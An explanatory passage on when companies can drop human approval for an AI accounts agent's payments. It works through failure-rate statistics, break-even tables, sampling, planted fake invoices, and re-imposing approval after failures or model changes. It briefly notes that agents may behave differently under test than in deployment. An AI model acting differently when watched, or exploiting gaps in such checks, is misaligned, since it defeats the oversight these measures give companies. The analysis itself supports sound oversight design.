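The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A company can also bring actions back into the covered set when samples or complaints show that the agent is getting worse. Deciding what counts as proof of reliability is difficult when serious failures are rare.

If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each action, the chance of $n$ actions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% when

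$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company therefore needs about 30,000 actions without a failure.

How low the failure rate must be before review can be dropped depends on what a failure costs. The accounts agent makes 1,250 payments a year, and the accounts department spends six minutes, or $4, reviewing each one. If the approver would catch every bad payment and the company would otherwise lose the full amount, review is worth dropping once the failure rate is below $4 divided by the size of the payment.

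| Size of payment | Failure rate at which review breaks even | Payments needed without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2% | 150 | 6 weeks |
| $4,200 | 0.095% | 3,150 | 2.5 years |
| $90,000 | 0.0044% | 67,500 | 54 years |

A fairly short good record can justify letting small payments through without review, but a good record can hardly ever justify this for very large ones. If the approver catches only half of the bad payments, review is worth less, and the $4,200 payments need a good record of about 15 months before they can skip it.

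The record can include only actions that someone checked properly, since an unnoticed error looks like a success. Payments that the approver rejected for good reason must also count as failures, even though no money left the company. For uncovered actions the record grows slowly, because only the sampled ones count. At 20 checks a day, the accounts department would need six years to check 30,000 actions.

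Companies can gather evidence faster by counting less serious mistakes, which are more common, or by planting fake invoices with altered bank details to see whether the agent tries to pay them. They can also pool their records, since a hundred companies using the same agent at this rate would make 67,500 payments in about six and a half months. But the agent may behave differently in a test or at another company, as Claude did when its vending machine business moved to the *Wall Street Journal*.

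Withdrawing an AI's freedom to act without approval requires much less evidence than granting it. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of a serious failure among a month's 104 payments would be about 1%. A single failure in the first month is therefore a good reason to require approval again until someone finds the cause.

Changing the model should also restart most of the count, because the old record belongs to a system the company no longer uses. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, the accounts agent will never complete the 2.5-year record for a $4,200 payment, so the company will have to keep the approval gate or rely on tests.
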